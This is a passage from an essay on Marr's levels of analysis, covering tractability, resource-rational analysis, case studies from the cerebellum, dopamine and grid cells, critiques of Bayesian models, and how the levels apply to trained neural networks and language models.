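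The one-bit adder is implementation relative to the arithmetic unit, but it has a task and a procedure of its own. Psychologists who overlook this can end up in pointless disputes. In 1985 Donald Broadbent argued that James McClelland and David Rumelhart's network model of memory was only an implementation, and that traditional psychological models described the algorithm. McClelland and Rumelhart answered that their model was at the algorithmic level and so competed with the traditional models. McClamrock points out that both kinds of model could describe algorithms, at different levels of detail.

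McClamrock keeps part of Marr's case for starting at the top. He argues that an investigator can't tell which small parts belong together in a larger unit without an account of what the unit does. This now looks too strong, because researchers have picked out known circuits from the worm's wiring alone.

Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski drew a similar distinction for the brain, between levels of analysis, such as Marr's, and levels of organization, which sort parts by size. The levels of organization run from molecules through synapses, neurons and networks to the whole nervous system, or from about a ten-billionth of a meter to a meter. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* points out that one can ask what a part of any size does and how it is implemented.

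Some neuroscientists still confuse Marr's levels with scales of organization. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) discuss the search for engrams, the physical traces of memories, in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*. Researchers can now switch individual cells on and off and see what an animal remembers, and some conclude that memory must be explained in terms of cells and molecules. Mace and her coauthors reply that Marr's scheme doesn't tie implementation to cells, because a researcher can choose any scale of organization as the implementational level. They also doubt that the brain's parts form a neat hierarchy. One neuron can belong to two groups, neither of which is part of the other, just as a drummer can play in both a rock band and a jazz quartet.

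Circuit data can therefore be useful above the implementation level, the lowest in Marr's scheme. A wiring diagram describes implementation if the question is how a fly feeds, but it can also help show what one small group of cells computes for another.

### Computations that would take too long

A computational theory can also fail because nothing could carry out the computation in time. Suppose a doctor considers 60 conditions, each of which a patient may or may not have, and wants to find the most probable combination given the symptoms. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 37 years. With ten more conditions, it would need about 37,000 years.

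A better algorithm might not have to check every combination, but this kind of inference is NP-hard, as Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explain in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but no one has proved, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Many theories of perception, language and decision-making attribute such computations to people, who finish in seconds. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) considers how psychologists could narrow down their theories by assuming that all human cognitive capacities are computationally tractable, meaning feasible in a realistic time.

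Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who explain much of human thought as optimal inference, have a reply that borrows Marr's birds. A bird flies without knowing any aerodynamics, and in the same way people may behave as if they had made the optimal calculation without actually making it. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, ask what "as if" could mean here:

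- The brain might do the calculation unconsciously. But NP-hardness limits every algorithm, conscious or not.
- Evolution might have worked out the answers in advance. But people deal with an unlimited variety of new situations, so it could not have stored an answer for each.
- The brain might use a rule of thumb that sometimes gives a different answer. But then it computes the function that the rule defines, and the original theory describes some other function.

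The brain might also compute only an approximation. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, point out that this can mean several things. An approximate diagnosis could be almost as probable as the best one, resemble it, or be very likely to be the best one. A diagnosis that is almost as probable as the best may list completely different conditions. Approximating is also often no easier than finding the exact answer. For the doctor's problem, even finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard.

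Van Rooij and her colleagues recommend restricting the theory to the situations that people normally handle. Birds can fly in ordinary weather but not in every imaginable storm, and a theory of their flight doesn't have to cover the storms. Such restrictions can make a very large difference. Kwisthout and van Rooij give the time for one step of a related inference as proportional to

cʷ × n

where *n* is the number of variables, *c* is the number of values each can take, and *w* is the treewidth, which is low when the connections among the variables are mostly local. For 60 yes-or-no variables with a treewidth of 3, this gives 2³ × 60, or 480. With a treewidth of 40, it gives about 66 trillion.

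A restricted theory also makes predictions. According to one analysis that Kwisthout and van Rooij cite, a listener can quickly infer what a speaker means if one goal is much more probable than the others and the speaker has few additional goals. If the theory is right, people should understand each other quickly in such conversations but may not in others.

Tractability is a weaker objection to Marr's position than shape from shading. The limit on what can feasibly be computed is mathematical and would apply equally to a silicon chip. A theorist has to check that some feasible algorithm exists, but does not have to know which one the brain uses. Marr would also have liked the remedy, which is to find a fact about the world that makes the problem easier, as he did for stereo vision.

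### Including the cost of thinking

A feasible computation may still not be worth the effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build this into the definition of the problem. They look for the procedure *h*, among those that a brain can carry out, that has the highest value of

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of computing it]

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The cost covers the time the procedure takes and the mental resources it ties up.

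Suppose that examining every option takes 8 seconds and leads to a choice worth 10 on average, while choosing the first acceptable option takes 2 seconds and leads to a choice worth 8. If each second spent lowers the value by 0.5, the thorough method is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the quick one 8 − 1 = 7, so the quick one is better. If each second lowers it by only 0.1, they are worth 9.2 and 7.8, and the thorough method is better. Lieder and Griffiths think that people don't have to work this out themselves, because evolution, development and learning have already done most of it.

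The analysis begins with a computational theory, as Marr recommended. The researcher then proposes a set of basic mental operations and how much time and effort each takes, derives the best procedure that uses them, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if necessary. The result is a hypothesis about the algorithm. Lieder and Griffiths use this approach to explain several apparent failures of rationality, including accepting the first option that is good enough. But the predicted procedure doesn't always match what people do. For example, when people judge which way most of the dots in a group are moving, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would require.

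Love objects that assumptions about processing resources don't belong at the computational level. Without them, however, a procedure meant to approximate a computational theory doesn't compute the function the theory specifies. He asks whether a sorting algorithm that fails to sort properly is still a sorting algorithm. Worse, another computational theory may match the procedure's output better.

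This is right as a reading of Marr. But the computational level is also supposed to explain why a computation is appropriate, and sometimes that explanation has to mention resources, such as the limited capacity of the optic nerve or, in the example above, the value of a second. Lieder and Griffiths quote Herbert Simon's remark that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". If we accept that, we can keep a computational level that explains why the brain computes what it does, but we have to give up Marr's view that the hardware has no influence on that level.

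### Working outward from the algorithm

Love (2015) had already recommended working "inside-out", starting with a model of the algorithm that researchers can test against both behavior and the brain. He argued that a computational theory often constrains the algorithm too little to be a good foundation, and that people fall short of the optimum for reasons other than limited capacity.

His example is how people sort things into categories. In prototype models, people compare a new item with the average of the category, while in exemplar models they compare it with the individual members they remember. Suppose the members of a category are all either 1 or 9 centimeters long. A new item 5 centimeters long matches the average exactly but isn't much like any of the members. In one study, Love and his colleagues found that people's behavior did not favor either model. They then used brain scans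 and found that changes in brain activity followed changes in the exemplar model's internal state more closely.

Brain data therefore helped researchers choose between two algorithms when behavioral data could not. Love adds that one could look at such scans "all day" without thinking of prototypes or exemplars, so researchers needed the ideas before the data could be useful. This supports a version of Marr's claim, but the ideas that had to come first were about the algorithm. Both models address the same task, and a theory of that task alone would not have produced either.

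The method assumes, as Love states openly, that changes in the model correspond to changes in brain activity that a scanner can detect. If the brain carried out the exemplar procedure in a way that scrambled this correspondence, the comparison would fail even though the model was correct. Researchers can learn less about the algorithm from the hardware, and vice versa, the more loosely the two are coupled.

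### What the levels explain separately

Bechtel and Shagrir hold that Marr's levels influence each other but still explain different things. They are answering critics who think a detailed account of the neurons is enough. The critics' best argument is that any real brain already contains its algorithm in the way its neurons connect, so a complete description of the neurons leaves nothing to add.

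Bechtel and Shagrir reply with the example of a circuit in which two parts inhibit each other. Under a wide range of conditions, such a circuit acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has become much weaker. John Tyson and his collaborators studied this pattern in the networks that control genes, but the principle doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. It explains why quite different mechanisms behave alike. Someone who knows only the details would have to simulate each mechanism separately and would miss what they have in common.

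This is a good argument for a separate algorithmic level. The argument for a separate computational level is that even a perfect simulation of the switch would not reveal why a cell needs one. Finding that out requires looking at what the cell does in its surroundings.

Bechtel and Shagrir also accept that research at each level can guide research at the others. Facts about the environment limit which algorithms could work, and facts about the components rule out algorithms those components could not carry out. Knowing the algorithm can lead researchers to notice features of the environment that matter to the animal.

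### Three kinds of independence

When Marr said the levels were loosely coupled, he could have meant that facts at one level don't settle facts at another, that each level explains something different, or that researchers can study one level without the others. Philosophers would call these logical, explanatory and methodological independence.

The levels are logically independent from the top down, because different algorithms can carry out the same computation and different hardware can run the same algorithm (multiple realizability). From the bottom up, they are only partly independent. As Love points out, what a program computes can't change while its algorithm stays the same. So the algorithm determines what the system computes, provided we know what its symbols stand for, but not why that computation is useful, which depends on what the system is connected to and what it is for.

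Explanatory independence largely holds for the questions, but not always for the answers. Answering "Why does the retina subtract neighboring signals?" leaves open "Which cells do the subtracting?", and vice versa. But a good answer to the first question involves the optic nerve, which is hardware.

Methodological independence is the weakest of the three. A mathematician can study shape from shading without considering neurons, as Horn did, and learn something true about the problem. But someone who wants to know what people compute when they look at a shaded surface has to consider what neurons can do, how long they take, and how people perform. Marr accepted this for algorithms, as his change of stereo algorithm shows, and he should have accepted it for computations too.

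The claim that a theory of the task must come first therefore needs a qualification. A researcher can begin with such a theory before knowing anything about the circuit, and will often do better that way. But when a task has several possible solutions, the researcher may have to study the circuit to find out which one the theory should describe.

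## Where theories of the task come from, and how they go wrong

Marr's advice to begin with the task helps only if researchers can find a good theory of the task before they study the circuit. The histories of four discoveries show where such theories have come from. Marr supplied the first case years before he gave the advice.

### The cerebellum: starting from anatomy

The cerebellum lies at the back of the brain, and damage to it makes movements clumsy. By 1967 John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai had described its cells and connections in unusual detail. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) wrote that this well-understood structure had received "no plausible interpretation", and he set out to provide one. He already had a rough idea of the task, because his supervisor, Giles Brindley, had suggested in 1964 that the cerebellum learns motor skills.

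Purkinje cells provide the only output from the cerebellum's cortex, and each has two kinds of input. A single climbing fiber winds around the whole cell and excites it powerfully. In the cat, about 200,000 parallel fibers also contact the cell. These come from tiny granule cells, which get their signals from mossy fibers. Marr estimated that about 7,000 mossy fibers can influence one Purkinje cell.

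Marr proposed that the climbing fiber provides a teaching signal. When an animal practices an action, the rest of the brain sends commands for a series of small movements, and each command also activates a particular climbing fiber. The mossy fibers carry information about the context in which the movement occurs. If a parallel fiber is active at about the same time as the climbing fiber, its synapse with the Purkinje cell becomes stronger. After enough practice, the context alone can make the Purkinje cell respond and trigger the movement. The movement produces a new context, which triggers the next movement. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they connect to, but Marr simply assumed that the nervous system can turn their signal into the right movement.

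The granule cells help keep similar contexts apart. Each has only four or five inputs and may need several of them to be active before it fires, so it responds to a particular combination of mossy fibers, which Marr called a codon. If two contexts share a fraction *s* of their active mossy fibers, they share about *s*ᴿ of their combinations of *R* fibers. Contexts that share 80% of their active fibers therefore share only about 41% (0.8⁴) of their combinations of four, and contexts that share 50% of their active fibers share about 6%.

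Marr also calculated how much one Purkinje cell could learn. If learning strengthens too many synapses, the cell will respond to everything, so he set a limit of 70%. If each context strengthens *n* of the 200,000 synapses at random, then the number of contexts *x* has to satisfy

(1 − n/200,000)ˣ > 0.3

A cell can learn about 480 contexts if each one activates 500 parallel fibers, but only 47 if each activates 5,000. Marr used this to explain the inhibitory Golgi cells, which he thought keep the number of active parallel fibers small by adjusting how many inputs a granule cell needs to fire.

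The theory is impressive and accounts for much of the anatomy. But it disappointed Marr, as he explained in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, because it suggested only that a versatile mechanical arm would need a very large and simple memory at some point. It didn't explain why the arm would need this memory or what the memory should contain.

### What became of Marr's cerebellum

Marr's most important prediction was that the synapses between parallel fibers and Purkinje cells change when the climbing fiber is active. They do, but Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, explain that they become weaker, as James Albus had proposed in 1971. This makes sense because Purkinje cells are inhibitory, so a Purkinje cell that fires less inhibits other cells less. Marr also predicted that no other synapses in the cerebellum change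 with learning. Several other kinds do, but he had said in advance that his theory could survive this.

The evidence on codons is mixed. Some recordings have found large numbers of granule cells active together, whereas the theory requires only a few. But Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, cite newer experiments in which few granule cells are active at once and the cells combine information from several senses. They think the theory of how the cerebellum learns has held up remarkably well in outline, but write that we still have no concise answer to what the cerebellum does.

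Most of the human cerebellum probably has little to do with movement, and parts of it are active during language and working memory tasks. In movement tasks, climbing fibers mostly seem to signal errors. In experiments on reward, they often signal that something surprising has happened without indicating whether it was good or bad, which would make them a poor source of the kind of teaching signal Marr had in mind.

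Even for movement, the cerebellum's circuit fits more than one task. Marr and Albus thought the cerebellum recognizes patterns, while Ito thought it controls movements, which requires an output that varies smoothly with the input. Kawato and colleagues side with Ito on most kinds of motor learning. They also use Marr's later scheme to argue that, if the levels are fairly independent, the cerebellum's uniform wiring doesn't imply that it performs a single computation.

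So Marr got most of the way to a learning mechanism using only anatomy and a one-line theory of the task, but these did not establish what the mechanism is for, which is what he later said would happen.

### Sound localization: starting from listeners

Like barn owls, people locate sounds partly by the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. Experiments on listeners had shown this long before anyone recorded from the relevant neurons. The puzzle was how neurons could measure the delay, because a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, more than ten times as long as a delay of 80 microseconds.

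The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested a solution in *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948). He imagined a row of cells, each connected to both ears by fibers of different lengths. A cell fires most when signals from the two ears reach it together, which happens when

arrival at left ear + travel time from left ear = arrival at right ear + travel time from right ear

If a sound reaches the left ear 80 microseconds before the right, the most active cell is the one whose signal from the left ear takes 80 microseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the right. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

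Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found a very similar arrangement in the barn owl's brainstem. Of the four cases, this one best supports Marr's order of research, because Jeffress knew what the system had to measure, worked out how it might do so, and gave physiologists something specific to look for.

Some evidence from mammals conflicts with Jeffress's scheme. David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported in 2001 that many cells in the guinea pig respond best to delays longer than the animal's small head can produce. A row of such cells couldn't indicate a sound's direction by which cell is most active. The guinea pig may instead compare how strongly two broad groups of cells respond, one on each side of the brain. In gerbils, the cells' preferred delays seem to depend on precisely timed inhibition as well as the length of fibers. Researchers still disagree about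 how far the scheme applies to mammals.

In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a reason for the difference. They calculated which preferred delays would allow the most accurate judgments and found that this depends on head size and sound frequency. Two groups of cells work best for small heads and low frequencies, while spreading the preferred delays out, as Jeffress did, works better for larger heads or higher frequencies. This is the kind of explanation Marr wanted, but it came after recordings had revealed the difference.

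### Dopamine: starting from a theory of learning

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to large areas of the brain. The theory that made sense of their activity began with experiments on rats in the 1960s. Leon Kamin first taught rats that one cue, such as a light, predicts a shock. He then paired the light with a second cue, such as a noise, before the same shock. The shock always followed the noise, but the rats learned very little about the noise because the light had "blocked" the learning.

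Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn in proportion to their surprise:

change in prediction = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction)

If the outcome is 1 and the light already predicts 1, the difference is zero and there is nothing left to learn about the noise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this rule in the 1980s. In their version, called temporal difference learning, a system updates its predictions from moment to moment without waiting for the outcome. The prediction error is

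δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and V is the amount of future reward the system expects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a cue appears at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 follows shortly afterward. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the errors are:

| Situation | Error when the cue appears | Error when the juice is due |
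| --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Wolfram Schultz and his coworkers had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys for more than a decade. Most of the neurons fired more after unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, these neurons fired at the cue and not at the juice, and they fired less than usual if the juice did not arrive. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, proposed that the neurons' activity above and below its normal level represents errors in predicting reward. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) then compared the theory with the recordings and called the connection "striking".

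Much of the circuit data therefore came first, but explaining them took a theory from outside neuroscience. That supports Marr's claim about explanation more than his claim about the order of research. Nobody had developed temporal difference learning to find out what dopamine does, and it is an algorithm, not a theory of the task. In *Memory, modelling and Marr*, Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015) put optimal control, or choosing the best actions, at the computational level, learning the future worth of actions at the algorithmic level, and dopamine neurons' prediction error signals at the implementational level.

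The theory's precision led to good experiments. If dopamine signals a prediction error, then activating dopamine neurons when a fully expected reward arrives should undo blocking. Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues tested this in rats in 2013, using light to activate the neurons, and the rats learned about the redundant cue.

The original theory also doesn't explain some findings. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many do not signal reward prediction errors. In some experiments, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the error should be zero. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the values of three successive places are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the error at the first step is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. One proposed repair is that value rises more steeply near the goal. With values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the errors rise from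 0.2 to 0.4, as the dopamine does. But ordinary learning would tend to remove those errors, so the repair is convincing only if independent evidence shows that the animal represents distance in a way that preserves them.

### Grid cells: starting from a recording

Marr's 1971 theory of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is more explicit about the task than his theory of the cerebellum. He proposed that the hippocampus stores the day's events and passes them to the neocortex overnight. Marr thought it could record at most one event per second, so it needed room for about 100,000, roughly the number of seconds in a day. It also had to recover a whole event from a fragment. In his model, the output cells excite one another, so a partly correct pattern can activate the missing cells.

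Marr graded his predictions with stars, as he and Poggio later did for stereo vision. Willshaw and colleagues judge the theory "impressively prescient", though hard to test because it simplifies the anatomy so much. In one later experiment, researchers removed a receptor needed for synaptic change from cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus. Mice without it could find a hidden platform when all the usual landmarks were visible, but had difficulty when most were missing. One would expect this if those cells help to complete patterns.

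Marr did not foresee the importance of space. He assumed that the hippocampus just stores whatever patterns it receives. But in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported hippocampal cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. To find where these "place cells" got their information, May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Trondheim began recording in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus.

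In 2005 Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and their colleagues described "grid cells" in the entorhinal cortex. Each cell fires at many places in an enclosure, and these places form a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The researchers were looking for a spatial signal, but no theory of navigation had led them to expect triangles.

Theorists have been arguing about the function of grid cells ever since. A popular idea is that they help an animal track its position by adding up its movements. Ila Fiete, Yoram Burak and Ted Brookings emphasized in 2008 that grids with different spacings also form a very compact code. Along a straight track, a grid with a spacing of 30 centimeters can't distinguish positions 30 centimeters apart. If a grid with a spacing of 40 centimeters is added, the combined pattern repeats only every 120 centimeters, and adding a third with a spacing of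 50 centimeters extends this to 6 meters. Others have extended the idea of a grid code from physical space to relations between concepts.

These proposals are partly compatible, and the recordings prompted all of them. Starting with the task would probably not have been quicker. Still, Marr's complaint about the grandmother cell also applies to the grid cell, because finding grid cells did not show why the brain has them.

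### Behavior before circuits

Jeffress's scheme and temporal difference learning both grew out of careful experiments on behavior. John Krakauer, Asif Ghazanfar and colleagues recommended starting there in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), because they worried that new tools for switching neurons on and off were encouraging researchers to skip this step. If switching off a group of neurons stops an animal from doing something, the neurons are necessary for the behavior, but that doesn't explain how they produce it. Krakauer and his coauthors argued that researchers should first work out the components of a behavior, then look for the neurons responsible.

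An earlier study, published in 2007 by Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer, illustrates the benefit. It tested whether people with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they would lose accuracy if they moved faster. Patients reached for targets at specified speeds. They were as accurate as healthy people at the same speed, but they needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. This suggests that they move slowly because they are unusually reluctant to make the effort, and that looking in the brain for a loss of accuracy would not have explained their slowness.

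This is good advice, but it differs slightly from Marr's, since he also wanted to know why a behavior solves a problem. It wouldn't have led anyone to grid cells either, because nothing in how a rat finds its way across a box suggests triangles. And choosing which behavior to study already requires some view of what the system is for.

### Did Marr give vision the wrong goal?

Marr's view of what human vision is for came partly from a lecture he heard at MIT in October 1973, in which the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described patients with brain damage. Patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognize a bucket from the side but vehemently denied that a view from above showed a bucket. Others, with damage on the left, often could not name an object or indicate its use, yet could show that they understood its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr concluded that vision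 can produce a description of an object's shape without using knowledge about the object. He made recovering such descriptions the main goal of his theory.

The psychologist James Gibson thought that perception picks up "invariants", patterns in the light that stay the same as an observer moves and that correspond to permanent features of the surroundings. Marr thought Gibson had come closer than anyone else to a computational theory and had asked exactly the right question, which was how we get constant perceptions from changing sensations. But Gibson denied that the brain processes information, and Marr thought this led him to badly underestimate the problem. Marr replied "Yes, to be sure, but how?" to Gibson's claim that the light specifies an object's rigidity.

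William Warren, who works in Gibson's tradition, directed the criticism at Marr instead in *Does This Computational Theory Solve the Right Problem?* (2012). Marr had assumed that vision recovers a metrically accurate description of the three-dimensional world that a person can use for any action. According to Warren, this makes the problem harder than necessary. Images don't contain enough information for such a description, so Marr had to add assumptions about the world, and these were often unreliable. People are poor at judging exact three-dimensional shape, though good at perceiving qualitative features such as hills, valleys and ridges.

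An animal can often act without any such description. Suppose a bird flies toward a branch of width *s* at speed *v* from a distance *d*. For a small branch, the angle it fills in the bird's eye is about *s*/*d*, and that angle grows at a rate of *sv*/*d*². Dividing the first by the second gives

(s/d) ÷ (sv/d²) = d/v

which is the time left before the bird arrives. At 10 meters and 5 meters per second, it is 2 seconds. The psychologist David Lee pointed out in 1976 that a driver could use this ratio to decide when to brake, without knowing the size, distance or speed of anything. Marr's housefly lands in a similar way, when the image in front of it expands fast enough.

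Warren's objection succeeds against the idea that human vision has a single goal of accurate reconstruction. But calculating the ratio is still information processing, so the objection doesn't count against Marr's method, which requires us to find out what vision is for. Guiding action may not be the only goal either. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a woman, known as D.F., who could not report the angle of a slot but could turn a card to the correct angle as she posted it through. Her case suggests that vision for action is partly separate from vision for recognition, and that Marr and Gibson each had a good account of one. Neither could have established this separation just by thinking about the task.

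A theory can also describe a real problem but assign it to the wrong circuit. In 1974 Marr proposed that the retina recovers the lightness of surfaces by a method based on Land and McCann's. The proposal was specific enough for physiologists to test, but according to *David Marr*, later experiments did not bear out its predictions, and the visual cortex probably separates surface color from illumination.

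### Bayesian models and the freedom to choose

Many recent theories of the task use Bayes' rule, which specifies how to combine new evidence with prior beliefs. Suppose a person sees a rod through fog and has to judge its length. If the errors in seeing and the lengths of rods both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

w × measured length + (1 − w) × typical length, where w = P/(P + N)

P is the variance of rod lengths in the world, and N is the variance of the errors in seeing them. The noisier the measurement, the more the person should rely on the typical length.

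Now suppose the rod looks 10 centimeters long and the person says 8. A theorist who is free to choose the prior beliefs can explain this in many ways:

| Assumed typical length | Assumed P | Predicted answer when N = 1 | Predicted answer in thicker fog, N = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cm | 2 | 8 cm | 7.0 cm |
| 6 cm | 1 | 8 cm | 7.3 cm |
| 7 cm | 0.5 | 8 cm | 7.6 cm |

If the person had said 12, the theorist could have explained that with a typical length of 14 and a P of 1. The theorist can also choose the goal. For instance, if overestimating is worse than underestimating, the best answer is lower.

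Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this a central complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They objected to models that explain behavior as rational without measuring the environment or considering how the mind carries out the calculation. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that theorists often choose prior beliefs, goals and other assumptions after seeing the data, and rarely check whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well.

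The perception of speed shows why they were concerned. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed in 2002 that people expect most things to move slowly. This would explain why faint patterns seem to move more slowly than bold ones, since people rely more on their expectations when the evidence is weak. But Peter Thompson and his colleagues reported in 2006 that faint patterns can seem to move faster than bold ones when both move quickly. A Bayesian can account for this result by changing the assumptions about noise or prior beliefs, but then the original success is weaker evidence for the theory.

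Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian modelers generally do not claim that people are optimal, and that critics should distinguish the framework from the models built within it. A particular model makes predictions that can fail, while the framework is more like a language for stating theories. Researchers should judge the framework by whether it leads to better theories than its rivals do.

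*Marr's attacks and more* (2015), a blog post by a Bayesian modeler, makes a similar defense. A theorist can calculate how an ideal observer would perform, compare this with what people do, and reject the assumptions if the two don't match. The post also describes an experiment on why people fail to learn certain patterns in artificial languages. Some participants got all the sentences on index cards, so they no longer had to remember them. They performed almost perfectly on some patterns, so memory had been the obstacle there, but other patterns remained difficult. Experiments like this can distinguish a mistake in the theory of the task from a limit on the person performing it.

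This reasonably answers the strongest version of the charge, but it doesn't justify a model whose assumptions come from the behavior it is supposed to explain. In the fog example, the three sets of beliefs lead to the same prediction in the first experiment but different predictions when the fog thickens, so the theorist has to run the second experiment to tell them apart.

Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, makes the harsher accusation that the theory's defenders retreat to metaphor or abstraction when critics ask how neurons could carry out Bayesian inference, but point to neural mechanisms when critics call the metaphor vague. Mangalam credits Williams with showing that supporters of one ambitious version, the free energy principle, avoid refutation by shifting between levels of analysis.

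Marr's scheme makes it easy to defend a computational theory against evidence about neurons, because such evidence often doesn't bear on the theory. This defense isn't evasive if the theorist uses it consistently. Someone who says that a model describes only the computation, and so isn't refuted when neurons behave differently, can't also cite neurons that behave as expected as evidence for the model.

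### Making a theory of the task testable

A theory of the task becomes testable when researchers measure its assumptions separately from the behavior they want to explain. Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Simoncelli did this in 2011 for judgments of orientation. They used people's errors to infer which orientations the visual system seems to expect, and found a preference for horizontal and vertical. They then measured the orientations in a collection of photographs and found a similar distribution. This agreement is evidence for the theory because the photographs could have shown a different distribution.

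The theory should also predict something its rivals do not. Efficient coding and edge detection both explain the retina's receptive fields in daylight, but only efficient coding readily explains why the surround disappears in dim light. Harper and McAlpine's theory of sound localization predicts that the best arrangement of cells changes with head size and frequency, so researchers can test it on species other than the ones that inspired it.

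A theory will also look better than it is if researchers test it only on the task it describes. Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine signals mostly fit the simplest version of temporal difference learning in tasks that version can solve. Its limits became clear only when animals did more complicated tasks.

Finally, a theorist can say in advance which results would refute the theory, as Marr did with his stars. "The cerebellum learns motor skills" is compatible with almost any wiring. Marr's claim that particular synapses become stronger when a climbing fiber is active was much riskier, and experiments showed that those synapses do change, but become weaker.

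## What a trained network computes

Someone who studies a brain has to work out what it is for. Engineers write down an objective for an artificial neural network before they train it, but that objective may not settle what the network is for. The trained network may compute something other than what the engineers intended, and people use language models for tasks that no engineer specified. The objective, the learned function and the user's task are all plausible candidates for the network's computational level.

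### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple curve. The weights start out random. Engineers run examples through the network, measure the error in its output, and calculate for every weight which small change would reduce the error. They make those changes and repeat the process a great many times. This procedure is gradient descent, and the quantity it improves is the training objective. A language model is a network that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its error during training is

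−log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the error is 1.39 if the model's probability for the actual next token was 1/4, and 0.69 if it was 1/2. To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Companies that build chatbots train the model further, both on examples of good answers and by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve. A chatbot therefore has several training objectives, though analysts have concentrated on next-token prediction.

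### The objective, the learned function and the user's task

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, place the goal of training at the computational level. One of their examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, it chooses actions that maximize reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses a form of temporal difference learning, the method on which the prediction-error theory of dopamine is based. The network and the software around it belong to the implementational level.

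They use this division to separate two meanings of a common complaint, that DQN plays the game Breakout without really knowing what a paddle or a ball is. The complaint could mean that the program has the wrong goal, because only its score counts. It could also mean that this type of network represents separate objects poorly. A better network would not resolve the first objection.

In 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and many colleagues proposed that neuroscientists try to identify the brain's objective functions, learning rules and architecture, the three things that engineers specify for an artificial network. Like Hasson and colleagues' direct-fit proposal, this requires researchers to discover the brain's objective.

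Knowing a network's training objective may not be enough to determine what the network computes. Suppose engineers train a network to calculate bills for two items, but one of the items is free in every training example. A network that adds the prices makes no errors on these examples. Neither does one that takes the cube root of the sum of their cubes, like the faulty cash register, because ∛(a³ + 0³) = a. But if the items are priced 3 and 4, the first network charges 7 and the second charges about 4.50.

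The choice of training objective affects which function a network learns, even when several functions fit the examples. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a case of this. In 2018, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn English statements into questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?", which fits two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The networks learned a shortcut of this kind, based on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

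Davies and Khakzar (2024) object in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis describes how a network learns, not what the finished network represents or which procedures it has acquired. Kelly similarly says in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the training objective constrains the system but doesn't describe it, and compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water."

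This objection is right, but the objective still matters. Marr asked what a system computes and why. The learned function is what the network computes, and the objective partly explains why, because training arrived at that function through changes that reduced the network's error. Neither settles whether the function is the right one, since the cube-root network met its objective and still gets bills wrong.

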